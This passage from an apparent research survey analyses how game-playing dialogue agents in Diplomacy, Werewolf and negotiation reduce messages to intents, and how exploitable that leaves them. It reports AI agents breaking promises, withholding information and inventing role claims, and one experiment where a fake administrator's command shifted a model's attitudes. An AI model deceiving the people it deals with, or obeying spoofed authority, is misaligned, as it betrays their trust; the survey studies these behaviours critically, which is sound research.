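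Some of the false alarms came from the parser. In one exchange, Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if an enemy forced its unit out of Serbia. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector reported a broken commitment when Italy didn't go there.

Other failures would remain even with a perfect parser. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human playing Italy. The human replied, "Of course!", and offered to work with Turkey against Austria as long as Turkey didn't build too many fleets. The reply was deceptive, but it didn't commit Italy to any particular order, so there was nothing to compare with Italy's final orders.

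### What players marked as lies

The study also asked the players themselves about lies, following a method that Peskov and colleagues introduced in 2020. Human players marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and marked each message they received according to whether they thought it was a lie. The table combines these marks with the results of the two detectors:

| Sender and recipient | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Broken commitments detected | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
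|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5.3% | not applicable | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | not applicable | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | not applicable | not applicable | 0.6% | 7.0% |

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports human lie rates of 3.7% toward Cicero and 0.6% toward humans, both as shares of all human messages. People wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other, so the table shows the 273 lies to Cicero and the 45 lies to humans as shares of the messages sent to each. This makes the difference smaller, but people still lied to Cicero more than two and a half times as often per message as they lied to each other.

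The broken-commitment detector doesn't show this difference. By its count, people broke commitments to Cicero slightly less often than commitments to other people. An analyst with only the moves would conclude that people were about as honest with Cicero as with each other.

The experts' lie labels also rarely matched the senders' own. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, senders marked 75 as lies, and the experts identified only 3 of those. The experts labelled another 13 messages as lies that the senders had not. In one of these, a player wrote "Yeah I am holding London", marked it as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. The detector's recall of 0.71 therefore means that it found 71% of what the experts could identify, and it probably found a much smaller share of what players meant as lies.

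Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it didn't hold grudges. That belief has some basis in Cicero's design. Its value function ignores past conversation, although the model that predicts other players' orders reads it. If lying to Cicero does the liar little harm on later turns, an opponent could exploit this repeatedly. However, the study doesn't estimate how many supply centers players gained by lying, and Cicero still usually won.

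Participants were poor at recognizing lies. They suspected 162 messages from other humans and were right about five. They also suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected humans, although Cicero broke fewer commitments by the detector's count. They may have been suspicious partly because they were talking with a machine. By the end of a game, they could identify Cicero fairly reliably, with an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81.

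The persuasion results are more favourable to Cicero. Humans got other humans to adopt a new move in about one attempt in five, but succeeded with Cicero in fewer than one in eleven. This fits Cicero's design, in which the planner checks proposals against expected scores. But the success rate for Cicero covers only whether it adopted moves that people suggested. If a friendly promise led Cicero to leave a border unguarded, that would not count as persuasion unless the message had asked for a specific move.

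### Games among copies of Cicero

The best evidence that little is lost by reducing messages to moves comes from 180 further games in the same study, in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. Three of the seven could communicate, and the other four played without messages. The researchers ran 60 games at each of three levels of communication:

- Cicero could write freely in English.
- Only messages in which the parser found a game action went through.
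- Cicero sent random messages from old Diplomacy games, matched by country and year.

The researchers then estimated how the country and the level of communication affected the final number of supply centers. Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centers. The best level of communication, parsed moves only, added 0.2 centers compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither parsed moves nor free English was significantly better than random messages.

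Messages without moves therefore seem to have added little to Cicero's average results against copies of itself. An agent designer could reasonably conclude that a planner of this kind doesn't need a richer set of intents to play well. But the experiment doesn't show that moves are the part of a message that matters, because random messages did about as well. If messages make almost no difference in these games, any way of shortening them will have little effect on the results, even if it drops something important.

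It also doesn't show that people couldn't exploit how Cicero interprets language. Cicero's own decoder wrote all the messages during these games, and it doesn't search for wording that would mislead the recipient. The seller who gives in to pleading would also look safe in such a test if buyers rarely pleaded.

The middle condition may have left the wording of messages intact, because the study describes it as a filter that lets through messages about game actions. If so, it tested the removal of small talk, and a warm promise of support could still have had a different effect from a cold one. The confidence interval also includes a gain of 0.9 centers, nearly a fifth of the 4.9 each player would have if seven players shared all 34 equally.

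A more direct test would limit Cicero to parsed moves in games against people. The researchers planned five to ten such games but didn't report any results. Even these games would mainly show whether Cicero needs free English to win, not how large the within-label gap is.

### Detecting deceptive proposals

The same group went on to ask whether the moves in a proposal can reveal that it is a trap. *Should I Trust You?* parses requests with AMR and scores the possible outcomes with Cicero's value function. The recipient can comply or follow their own plan, and the proposer can keep the promise or betray the recipient. Let R be the recipient's expected score and S the proposer's, each depending first on the recipient's choice and then on the proposer's. The method calculates three quantities:

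$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= R(\text{comply}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{own plan}, \text{keep}) \\
\text{switch} &= R(\text{comply}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{comply}, \text{betray}) \\
\text{edge} &= S(\text{comply}, \text{betray}) - S(\text{own plan}, \text{betray})
\end{aligned}
$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by complying if the promise is sincere. Switch is how much less a complying recipient gets if the promise is insincere, and edge is what the betrayer gains from the recipient's compliance. As a made-up example, suppose Italy expects a score of 0.15 from its own plan. If it follows Austria's proposal instead, it expects 0.20 if Austria keeps its word and 0.11 if Austria betrays it. Bait is then 0.05 and switch is 0.09. If betrayal earns Austria 0.19 when Italy complies and 0.14 when Italy doesn't, edge is 0.05.

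A small neural network combines these values with a numerical representation of the message's text to decide whether the message is a lie. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected. Players had marked 80 of these messages as lies. The network flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies, so its precision was 0.95. It missed the other 61 lies, so its recall was 0.24. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, caught 55% of the lies when asked directly, but it flagged almost half of all messages, and less than 10% of the messages it flagged were lies.

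The parser found no negotiated move in 41 of the 61 missed lies, and none of those 41 was categorized as a lie about moves, so they contained no proposal to score. Correcting the parser's errors by hand in the other 20 raised recall only to 0.30. A better parser would therefore help a little, but the method would still miss most lies.

A rough count of the whole collection suggests the same thing. Players marked 842 of its 17,289 messages as lies, and only 286 of the lies contained a word such as "support", "move" or "attack". This keyword count is crude, since a lie about a move may use none of these words. But *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains another detector on the same data, quotes a lie that mentions no move, in which Italy asks whether the two players are friends and claims that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth".

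The network was also less precise on a larger set of games that included Cicero. Reviewers agreed that 73% of the messages it flagged were deceptive, but they judged deception by comparing promises with the sender's final orders, so a false declaration of friendship would not have counted.

Players can also mislead by saying nothing. An account of professional players' experience with Cicero in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Cicero sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have hurt its position. An encoder that labels utterances can't record a player's failure to reply, although an ally may learn a lot from it.

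### Talk without moves in human games

Outside the Cicero games, some evidence links success to talk that isn't about moves. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* used a language model to label eight tactics in a large set of human games and compared them with the supply centers players gained each year. Discussing moves had the highest correlation with gains, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20, apologies at 0.18 and compliments at 0.15.

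These results support using moves as the main component of an intent, but also suggest that moves may not be enough. The correlations don't establish that rapport helps players gain supply centers. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player who is doing well may have more allies to write to. A model that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centers was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

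### Newer models playing with messages

Later studies had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without a planner like Cicero's to keep their messages and orders consistent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One instance of GPT-4o picked out promises and sorted them by type, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

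These rates are not comparable with the rates of about 1% in the Cicero games, which are shares of all messages, including those that promise nothing. Some broken promises may also have been mistakes, because the count includes failures to act and general-purpose models in this study often gave orders that the game software rejected. All four models broke promises to attack or give support about 60% to 78% of the time. They broke promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep because they require no action, at most 30% of the time.

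*SPIN-Bench* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 1,864 negotiation messages and found that, for every model tested, more than 98% matched the model's stated objectives. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a message can fit an objective and still contain a promise that the model doesn't keep. Allowing messages also made OpenAI's o1 play worse, and it finished with far fewer supply centers than it did without them.

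Some messages from language agents are hard to check against a single turn's orders. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Diplomacy agents that use possessive language to claim territory. In one message, France guarantees that its units will never enter Burgundy or Prussia. A detector that looks only at the current turn's orders would treat the promise as kept even if France invaded a year later. In another message, France calls Burgundy vital to its growth, which warns its neighbours without stating an order.

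Researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving players a separate channel for formal offers. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game for language models, does this for peace, ceasefires and ultimatums. The software recorded 119 of these offers and the response to each, and the models accepted only 7. The models also sent 1,804 free messages, whose effects are much harder to determine because no rule defines what counts as accepting them.

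One experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy* measured an effect of messages that a list of moves would leave out. The researchers set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relations in a single round of messages. They ran 20 trials of each method of persuasion. Lies and sincere apologies won countries over more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. The same small model, Mistral Small, played all the other countries, so stronger models may be harder to sway. The researchers also measured only changes in declared attitudes, and stopped the experiment before they could see whether these changes led to different orders.

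## Agents that learn their set of intents from dialogue

Cicero's intents are orders defined in the rules of Diplomacy. Most messages in haggling or Werewolf don't correspond to such orders, so designers must either write a list of intents by hand or have a program find one in recorded or simulated conversations. A learned list can include moves that no designer thought of. But the program has to group messages by something it can measure, such as similar wording, and messages that are similar by that measure may affect a listener very differently.

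### Dialogue acts and agents that stopped speaking English

He et al. call their hand-written intents dialogue acts. Their haggling system has fewer than ten, some of which include a rounded price. A neural network predicts each act from the previous ones. They first trained it to imitate people, then used reinforcement learning. In one version, the agent received a reward of 1 for a deal at its own target price, 0 for a deal halfway between the two sides' targets, and −1 for no deal. For comparison, they trained other agents the same way to choose words instead of acts.

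The agents that chose words stopped talking like people. The one trained to get a good price used three sentences for 81.6% of its messages, and those trained for fair deals or long conversations used three sentences for all of theirs. People who haggled with the price-seeking agent rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.8 for the version that chose acts and 4.3 for human partners.

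The act-choosing agent learned to insist on its first offer because it had trained against an imitation of human negotiators that often gave in after a few refusals. Real people got annoyed and agreed to a deal only 22% of the time. The agent got its full target price in those deals, for a reward of 1, and received −1 when there was no deal, so its average reward against people was 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. A more modest agent, which imitated human acts and split the difference on price, averaged about −0.08.

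### Latent actions

Hand-written acts suit only simple domains, so researchers tried to learn the list from data. A latent action is a label that a neural network invents during training, with no name or definition from a person. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, split the writing of a message x after a conversation c into two steps:

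$$p(x, z \mid c) = p(z \mid c)\; p(x \mid z)$$

The first network picks a latent action z, and the second, the decoder, turns it into words. Both learn from human dialogues. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the first network, in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla \log p(z_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

where R_t is the reward that follows turn t. Latent actions that lead to high rewards become more likely, and the decoder stays as it was.

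This was meant to protect fluent language, because a reward for a good price contains no information about grammar. In an agent that chooses individual words, the same parameters determine what to offer and how to form a sentence, so an update that improves the offers can damage the sentences. It is also harder to tell which choices earned the reward, because a negotiator who sends five 15-word messages chooses 75 words but would choose only five latent actions.

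A frozen decoder can still produce bad English if it receives latent actions unlike those it saw in training. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by training the decoder on actions drawn from the same network that will choose them later. Their best system's success rate on a set of tourist-information dialogues was 18.2 percentage points higher than the previous best. That test replayed recorded conversations, so nobody responded to what the system wrote.

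These agents can also have too many latent actions for a game over them to be solved. Each action consists of several independent variables, and ten variables with 20 values each would give about 10^13 combinations, more than any equilibrium solver could list.

### Labels based on what happens next

Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, use a much smaller set, with 50 labels for each collection of items to be divided. Their players split books, hats and balls, and each player values the items differently. Yarats and Lewis choose labels that help predict the next message and the final deal. The network that makes these predictions receives only the labels of past messages, so a label has to record whatever matters for the rest of the conversation. Earlier methods chose labels that help reconstruct the message itself, which tends to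 group messages with similar wording.

In a negotiation over two books, a hat and two balls, one learned group of messages contains "i want the hat" and "i need the hat. you can have all the books and the balls", which propose the same deal in different words. A comparison model that skipped the separate step of learning labels from how the dialogue continued put a demand for the hat and one book in the same group as an offer to give the hat away. Against a standard word-by-word model, which uses no labels, the full system averaged 6.75 points and another copy of the word-by-word model averaged 5.33. The comparison model averaged 4.68, so using poor labels was worse than using none.

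Adjusting only the choice of label also kept the language more natural. An agent trained this way repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent that adjusted everything and alternated between rewards and imitation. Human partners noticed less of a difference, rating the label-choosing agent's language 3.60 out of 5 after reinforcement learning and the word-by-word agent's 3.52.

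Freezing the decoder seriously limits tests of exploitability. Yarats and Lewis observe that an agent that chooses its own words can earn high rewards by finding uninterpretable strings that its partner never saw in training. These strings are successful attacks and show that the partner makes concessions in response to nonsense, though a designer who wants a fluent negotiator will regard them as a failure. An attacker with a frozen decoder can hardly ever send them, so a test that uses such an attacker measures only abstract exploitability and could miss a large within-label gap.

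### A Werewolf agent that chooses among three messages

The Werewolf agents described here play a seven-player version of the game. Two players are Werewolves and know each other's identity. The other five are villagers, including a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the Werewolves pick a victim, the Seer learns whether one chosen player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. During the day, the survivors each speak once and then vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they eliminate both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

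In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built an agent, later called SLA, to correct a bias in how language models choose actions. They asked GPT-4 to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then play. It gave the correct equilibrium in all 100 trials but still chose rock too often, so an opponent could gain an advantage by always playing paper. In Werewolf, a plain language-model agent tended to kill player 0 on the first night, which a Doctor could exploit by always protecting player 0.

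SLA first has a language model sort the evidence and guess each player's role. The model then proposes three messages, one at a time, and is told to make each strategically different from the earlier ones. For one Werewolf, it proposed claiming to be the Seer and accusing player 1, casting suspicion on players 2 and 3, or saying little. A small separate network chooses one of the three. It learned through reinforcement learning, playing with and against earlier versions of itself and six language-model agents with fixed styles, such as "quiet follower" and "aggressive accuser".

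The network receives each proposal as an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. It can therefore take wording into account, although the embedding also covers the private reasoning behind each message. SLA has no fixed list of intents. Its options change every turn, so a solver such as CFR has no common set of moves to work with. SLA also can choose only from messages that the language model proposes.

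Xu and colleagues compared SLA with an agent modelled on Cicero that learned to choose from 13 fixed actions. Seven of these target a particular player, four claim a role, and the other two are "do not reveal role" and "idle". A Werewolf whose teammate is under suspicion might want to defend the teammate, join the accusation or change the subject, and none of the 13 actions reliably produces any of these. Still, when playing as the villagers against SLA's Werewolves, the 13-action agent won 27% of games, only slightly less than SLA's 30%.

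Talk matters in this game. Five agents won between 16% and 30% of games against SLA when they could speak, but only 4% to 6% when they stayed silent. In games among copies of Cicero, by contrast, random messages did about as well as real ones. Choosing among the three proposals mattered less. When SLA used a single unselected message but kept its trained votes and night actions, its win rate fell from 30% to 28% as villagers and from 70% to 66% as Werewolves, which is within the margin of error.

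SLA also played with 140 people in groups of seven. When one SLA agent joined six humans, it won 52% of games, the same rate as a human in that seat. A language model without the choosing network won 42%.

### Turning Werewolf talk into clusters

Xu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SLA, introduced Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO) in 2025. It gives Werewolf a finite list of messages so that a solver can be used. The method repeats a cycle of collecting messages, grouping them, solving the resulting abstract game and retraining the language model.

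First, a model with 8 billion parameters plays 1,000 games against itself. Whenever a player has to speak, the model writes three different messages and sends one at random. An embedding model converts each message into 1,536 numbers. The k-means algorithm then picks k central points, assigns each message to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its messages, and repeats the last two steps. The resulting clusters are the intents. Werewolves start with three intents and every other role with two, and each cycle adds one more.

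In the first cycle, the Werewolf clusters roughly corresponded to posing as an ordinary villager, posing as the Seer or Doctor, and accidentally admitting to being a Werewolf. In later cycles, the accidental admissions disappeared, and clusters appeared for inventing Seer results and defending a teammate. The Seer's messages came to include direct accusations and requests for everyone to vote together.

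LSPO then replaces each discussion message with its cluster, leaves votes and night actions unchanged, and runs CFR on this abstract game. The game is too large to search completely, so LSPO uses Deep CFR, in which a neural network estimates regrets from sampled games. From each point in a sampled game, it searches a few moves ahead and then plays out the rest using its current strategies. CFR's equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover this game, because it has seven players, who also earn individual rewards for surviving and for voting correctly.

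There are too few clusters to reliably record whom a message accuses. After three cycles, a Werewolf has five labels but six other players to talk about. In the abstract game, a villager deciding how to vote may therefore know that player 2 accused someone but not whom. The hand-written list of 13 actions does record this, because it has a separate action for targeting each player.

### A preference rule that contradicts its formula

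To carry the solution back into language, LSPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO). This method takes pairs of messages written for the same situation and trains a language model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each of the three messages from the first step belongs to a cluster, and the regret of its cluster determines which message is preferred. Xu and colleagues write that a message with a lower regret value is preferred, but their formula for regret implies the opposite. In simplified notation, it is

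$$R_{\text{new}}(a) = R_{\text{old}}(a) + \big[\,U(a) - U(\text{current strategy})\,\big]$$

where U is the expected payoff, so a higher value means that action a would have done better. Suppose that claiming to be the Seer would earn 4, keeping quiet would earn 1, and a player now does each half the time. The current strategy earns 2.5, so claiming gets a regret of +1.5 and keeping quiet gets −1.5. CFR would claim to be the Seer next time, whereas the stated rule would train the model to keep quiet.

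The sentence may be a slip, or the researchers may have meant regret at having chosen an action rather than regret at not having chosen it. The agents improved with training, which suggests that the program used the sensible direction, but anyone reproducing the work would have to check.

Ranking messages by regret causes another problem, even when the ranking is in the right direction. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, all three moves have the same expected payoff, and their regrets differ only by chance. A preference pair records which of two moves is better but not how often to play each, so training on such pairs could push a model towards whichever move happened to be slightly ahead. DPO may therefore bring back some of the predictability that CFR was meant to remove.

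### What the win rates show

Xu and colleagues tested LSPO agents from the first, second and third cycles against the final version of LSPO, in 100 games per side. The agents won 54%, 63% and 73% of games as Werewolves, and 18%, 23% and 27% as villagers. With this many games, chance alone would rarely produce the rise in the Werewolf win rate from the first to the third cycle, but it could easily produce the rise in the villager win rate.

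The final version of LSPO faced the same opponent as four other agents. ReAct and ReCon rely on prompting alone, and the Cicero-like agent uses the list of 13 actions:

| Agent | Win rate as Werewolves | Win rate as villagers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.58 ± 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.38 ± 0.11 |
| ReCon | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.38 ± 0.10 |
| Cicero-like | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.05 |
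| SLA | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.10 |
| LSPO | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.11 |

The last row shows LSPO playing against itself, so its overall figure has to be 0.50. The Cicero-like agent scored 0.06 lower, and its reported range overlaps LSPO's. On each side separately, the two differ by about one standard error. These games are weak evidence that learned clusters beat a short hand-written list, though LSPO may well be better.

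These figures record how five agents did against one opponent. None of the five was trained to beat LSPO, so the figures don't measure exploitability. A solver could in principle calculate exploitability in the abstract game, but the result would describe the strategy that CFR found there, not the language model that plays Werewolf and reads every word of the discussion.

### Do similar messages have similar effects?

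LSPO treats all messages in a cluster as the same move, which is reasonable only if messages with similar embeddings affect the game in similar ways. An obvious exception would be "I checked player 4, and he is a Werewolf" and "I checked player 4, and he is not a Werewolf", which share almost all their words but should lead to opposite votes. Xu and colleagues don't report a test of this assumption. One could test it directly by swapping different messages from the same cluster into the same moment of a game and seeing whether the votes change.

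Two results count against the assumption. In the task of dividing books and hats, labels based on what happened next did much better than the comparison model's labels. In the poker experiment, grouping hands by their descriptions gave more exploitable strategies than grouping them by strategic features. The most relevant evidence comes from ARIA, a training method by Yang and colleagues that relies on a similar assumption and partly tests it.

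An agent rarely says exactly the same thing twice, so if each message gets credit only for the result of its own game, luck has a large influence. ARIA therefore embeds the messages, groups them by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups, and labels each message with its group. It then gives each message the average reward of all messages with the same label and the same history of labels. For example, if two messages that offer a concession share a label and history, and one led to a win (1) and the other to a loss (0), both get 0.5, before a discount for how early they came.

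Yang and colleagues justify this with the law of total variance. If A is the reward credited to a message and C is its group, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid C)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[A \mid C])$$

Averaging removes the first term, the variation within groups. Much of that variation is luck, but it also includes any real effect of wording.

In the earlier example of the pleading buyer, the seller concedes to 20% of plain requests and 90% of pleading ones, and 5% of requests are pleading. If a concession counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance within the label is 0.180, of which about 0.157 comes from luck and 0.023 from wording. Averaging removes both and credits every request with 0.235, so the buyer learns faster whether to ask at all but never learns to plead. An attacker trained this way would be poor at finding a within-label gap.

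The researchers prove that averaging introduces little bias if all the messages in a group are nearly interchangeable. In any situation where two of them could be used, their rewards must differ by at most ε, and so must the probabilities of what happens next. Plain and pleading requests fall far short of this condition, because their chances of getting a concession differ by 0.7. The proof doesn't show that messages with similar embeddings meet the condition.

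ARIA tests whether its groups are too broad by increasing the number of groups one at a time and measuring how much the average rewards change. It stops when ten further splits in a row would each change them by less than 0.01 per message on average. If a split separated the pleading requests from the plain ones, the average change across all requests would be 0.067, and ARIA would keep the distinction. But if only one request in 200 pleaded, the change would be 0.007, below the threshold, even though pleading worked just as well. Because the score depends on how common a message is, ARIA can leave a rare message in a broader group even if it wins almost every time.

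Similarity alone was a poor guide to the number of groups. In a price negotiation game, standard measures of cluster quality were best with just two groups. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent with a looser threshold that gave two groups, it won 38.0% of negotiations, no better than the 38.3% it won before training. With ARIA's usual threshold, it won 45.8%. In a game about dividing money, the looser threshold gave four groups, and the agent won 43.9% of games, compared with 53.2% at the usual threshold. Sorting messages by similarity into so few groups lost distinctions that mattered, and LSPO uses about as few clusters. The comparison isn't exact, since ARIA uses its groups only to share rewards during training, and the trained agent reads and writes ordinary text.

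### Expanding the set

The LSPO paper acknowledges that its learned set of intents is incomplete and warns that an utterance from outside the set could exploit an agent. The method expands the set after each round of training. The model plays new games, and the program groups the new messages into one more cluster than before. As evidence that this works, the paper reports that accidental confessions disappeared and new bluffs appeared.

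Expansion improves coverage of the messages LSPO's own model generates, but not necessarily of those an opponent might send. The new messages all come from a model that has just been trained to favour some kinds of message over others, so a person or a different language model could use an approach that never came up in those games. Asking for three strategically different messages each time helps, but they still come from the same model.

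K-means minimizes the total squared distance between messages and their cluster centres, so with four or five clusters it also usually puts a few odd messages into the nearest large group, regardless of whether those messages win games. Xu and colleagues compare their cycle with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which also solves a small game, enlarges it and solves it again. PSRO adds a strategy because it beats the current solution, whereas LSPO adds a cluster whether or not its messages exploit anything.

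### Agents that name their own strategy

Newer language models can describe a plan before they speak, so an agent can write its own intents as it plays. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, apply this approach to repeated negotiations. In one game, a seller whose cost is 43 faces a buyer with a budget of 63, and neither knows the other's figure. Each move has a structured part, such as a price offer, and a free-text message.

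At each turn, the agent generates five strategies, such as "tit-for-tat" or "fair split", and writes a move for each. It then simulates the rest of the conversation after each move, with a second model, given the earlier negotiations, playing the opponent. The agent makes the move with the best simulated result. Naming strategies before writing moves produced more varied messages and prices than asking for five moves directly, and it usually led to better results. With Qwen as buyer, the method improved the reward over the unaided model by 10.0 on the study's scale, compared with 1.6 without the naming step. However, skipping that step did slightly better when Llama moved second in a resource-trading game.

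How well the agent chooses depends on how accurately it simulates its opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a move's estimated value is at most the sum of the errors in predicting the opponent's later turns. If each of five predictions is off by 0.05, the estimate can be off by as much as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stubborn haggling agent had a similar problem, since its simulated partner gave in more easily than people did, but Liu and colleagues' agent updates its model of the opponent after every negotiation.

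Another of their results shows why no list of strategies can be complete. For any way of negotiating, there is some opponent against whom it earns at most 1/M of the best possible result, where M is the number of messages the agent could send. For example, an opponent might agree to a good deal only after reading one particular sentence, like a password. The agent must send at least one of the M messages with a probability of 1/M or less, and that message could be the password. Anyone who knows the password can heavily exploit this opponent, but an attacker who picks from sensible strategies would almost certainly never find it.

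### Comparing the sets

The methods differ in who can understand the intents and in what they leave out:

| Source of the intents | Who can read them | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dialogue acts | Anyone | Reasons, side offers and appeals to sympathy |
| Latent labels | Nobody directly, though people can look at sample messages | Whatever didn't help the network with its training task |
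| A few proposed messages | Anyone, since each option is a complete message | Every message the model didn't propose |
| Clusters of embeddings | Nobody directly, though people or another model can summarize samples | Wording, and with few clusters also details such as who is accused |
| Strategies the agent names itself | Anyone, if the message really follows the stated strategy | Strategies the agent didn't think of, and other ways to word each one |

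Summaries can make clusters look more uniform than they are. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 16 clusters of bargaining messages, and it produced a neat tree that separates offers from decisions, then divides offers into types such as exploratory and compromising. Those names describe what the messages in a cluster have in common, so they would not reveal a single persuasive message among others that are not.

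A strategy that an agent states for itself is easier to read, but the agent's message may not match it. SLA's Werewolves sometimes reasoned privately as Werewolves and then accidentally revealed their role in the discussion. The stated strategies also change from turn to turn, so there is no fixed set of alternatives for calculating NashConv.

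## Equilibrium calculations over fixed lists of messages and instructions

If a designer fixes the list of moves before play begins, a solver can compare an agent's strategy with every alternative on the list. The result may apply less well to the real game if players can make moves that aren't on the list. In one line of Diplomacy research they can't, because the agents communicate only through formal contracts.

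### Contracts that leave no room for wording

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that played Diplomacy without messages and let them make contracts about the coming turn. A contract between players i and j is a pair of sets (R_i, R_j), where R_i contains the actions that player i can take without breaking the contract.

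The researchers tested two protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only contract two players can make is peace, which takes effect if both propose it. Neither may then move into a region the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help another unit do so. Under Propose-Choose, a contract specifies one complete action for each side. Each player can send one proposal to each of the others, then chooses one of the proposals it has made or received. In the basic version, two players have a deal only if they choose the same proposal.

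The agents simulate the next turn under a sample of contracts and look for the Nash bargaining solution, the contract with the largest product of the two players' gains over having no contract. For example, a contract that raises both players' chances of winning by 0.02 has a product of 0.0004, so it beats one that raises them by 0.05 and 0.005, which has a product of 0.00025. When everyone had to keep their contracts, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that did not negotiate under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal.

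Promises in Diplomacy aren't binding, so Kramár and colleagues next added agents that break them. The stronger kind agrees to a contract and assumes that its partner will keep it. It then simulates several actions, including ones the contract forbids, and takes the best. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Punishing deviators removed most of this advantage. A sanctioning agent keeps its own contracts, but once another player breaks a contract, it chooses actions that maximize its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose an attack would lower the agent's chance from 0.20 to 0.18 and the deviator's from 0.30 to 0.22. An ordinary agent would not attack, but a sanctioning agent would, because the difference rises from −0.10 to −0.04.

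The researchers then tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a threshold and the others' ability to retaliate falls below another. With the best thresholds, it won 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game has a winner, the 1.7% increase means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The tuned deviator honoured at least 99.7% of its contracts, and it broke the others on average around turn 82 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 under Propose-Choose.

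Agents in this game can communicate only through contracts, so there is no within-label gap. But 1.7% is only a lower bound on what an opponent could gain, because the researchers tuned just two numbers. A different attacker might look for contracts whose value the other agents misjudge. Punishment also leaves the punisher worse off, and Kramár and colleagues describe a population of sanctioning agents as only near an equilibrium.

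### Instructions as moves

The framework that Gemp and colleagues built allows free text but gives the solver a short list of instructions to choose from. They tested it on three kinds of dialogue:

- In fruit trading, each player has some fruit and a private value for each type. The listed instructions are to use a calm, assertive or submissive tone, or "any", which leaves the tone to the model. A player's payoff is the change in the value of their fruit.
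- In meeting scheduling, each player has private preferences about the days they are free. The instruction is which day to propose, and both players get zero if they don't agree.
- In debate, the instruction is to argue from logic (logos), the speaker's authority (ethos) or emotion (pathos). A model scores each debater 0 or 1.

A short dialogue about trading fruit can be modeled as a game tree. Chance first gives each trader some fruit and a set of private values. The first trader chooses a tone, and a language model writes a message following that instruction. The model could write many messages in the same tone, so the tree treats its output as a chance event with a fixed number of sampled results. The second trader reads the message but doesn't see the instruction, then chooses a tone for the reply, which the model also writes. In a separate call, a language model reads the finished dialogue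 and assigns the payoffs.

With four tones and two sampled messages for each, there are 8 possible openings, each with 8 possible replies, which makes 64 dialogues for one deal of the fruit. The model must write 72 messages and score all 64 dialogues. Adding a third message to each dialogue would raise the number of dialogues to 512, so the games have to be short and the lists small.

In one of the published dialogues, Alina and Elroy both value a banana at 5 and a kiwi at 1. Elroy's last message offers one banana for two of Alina's kiwis. The scoring model treats this as a completed trade, although Alina never accepts the offer in the part of the dialogue that Gemp and colleagues print. They acknowledge that the traders should ideally have confirmed it. Alina's payoff is therefore 5 − 2 = 3 and Elroy's is 2 − 5 = −3. Elroy would have done better not to trade, and a solver would avoid tones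 that tend to lead to this ending.

The scoring model also makes worse mistakes. In another dialogue, John and Elroy are still haggling, and the model's output correctly states that they haven't agreed. The model then scores a nonexistent trade in which Elroy gives six kiwis for four blueberries, using John's value for the blueberries instead of Elroy's. It gives Elroy a payoff of −2, but the correct payoff is 0 because no trade took place.

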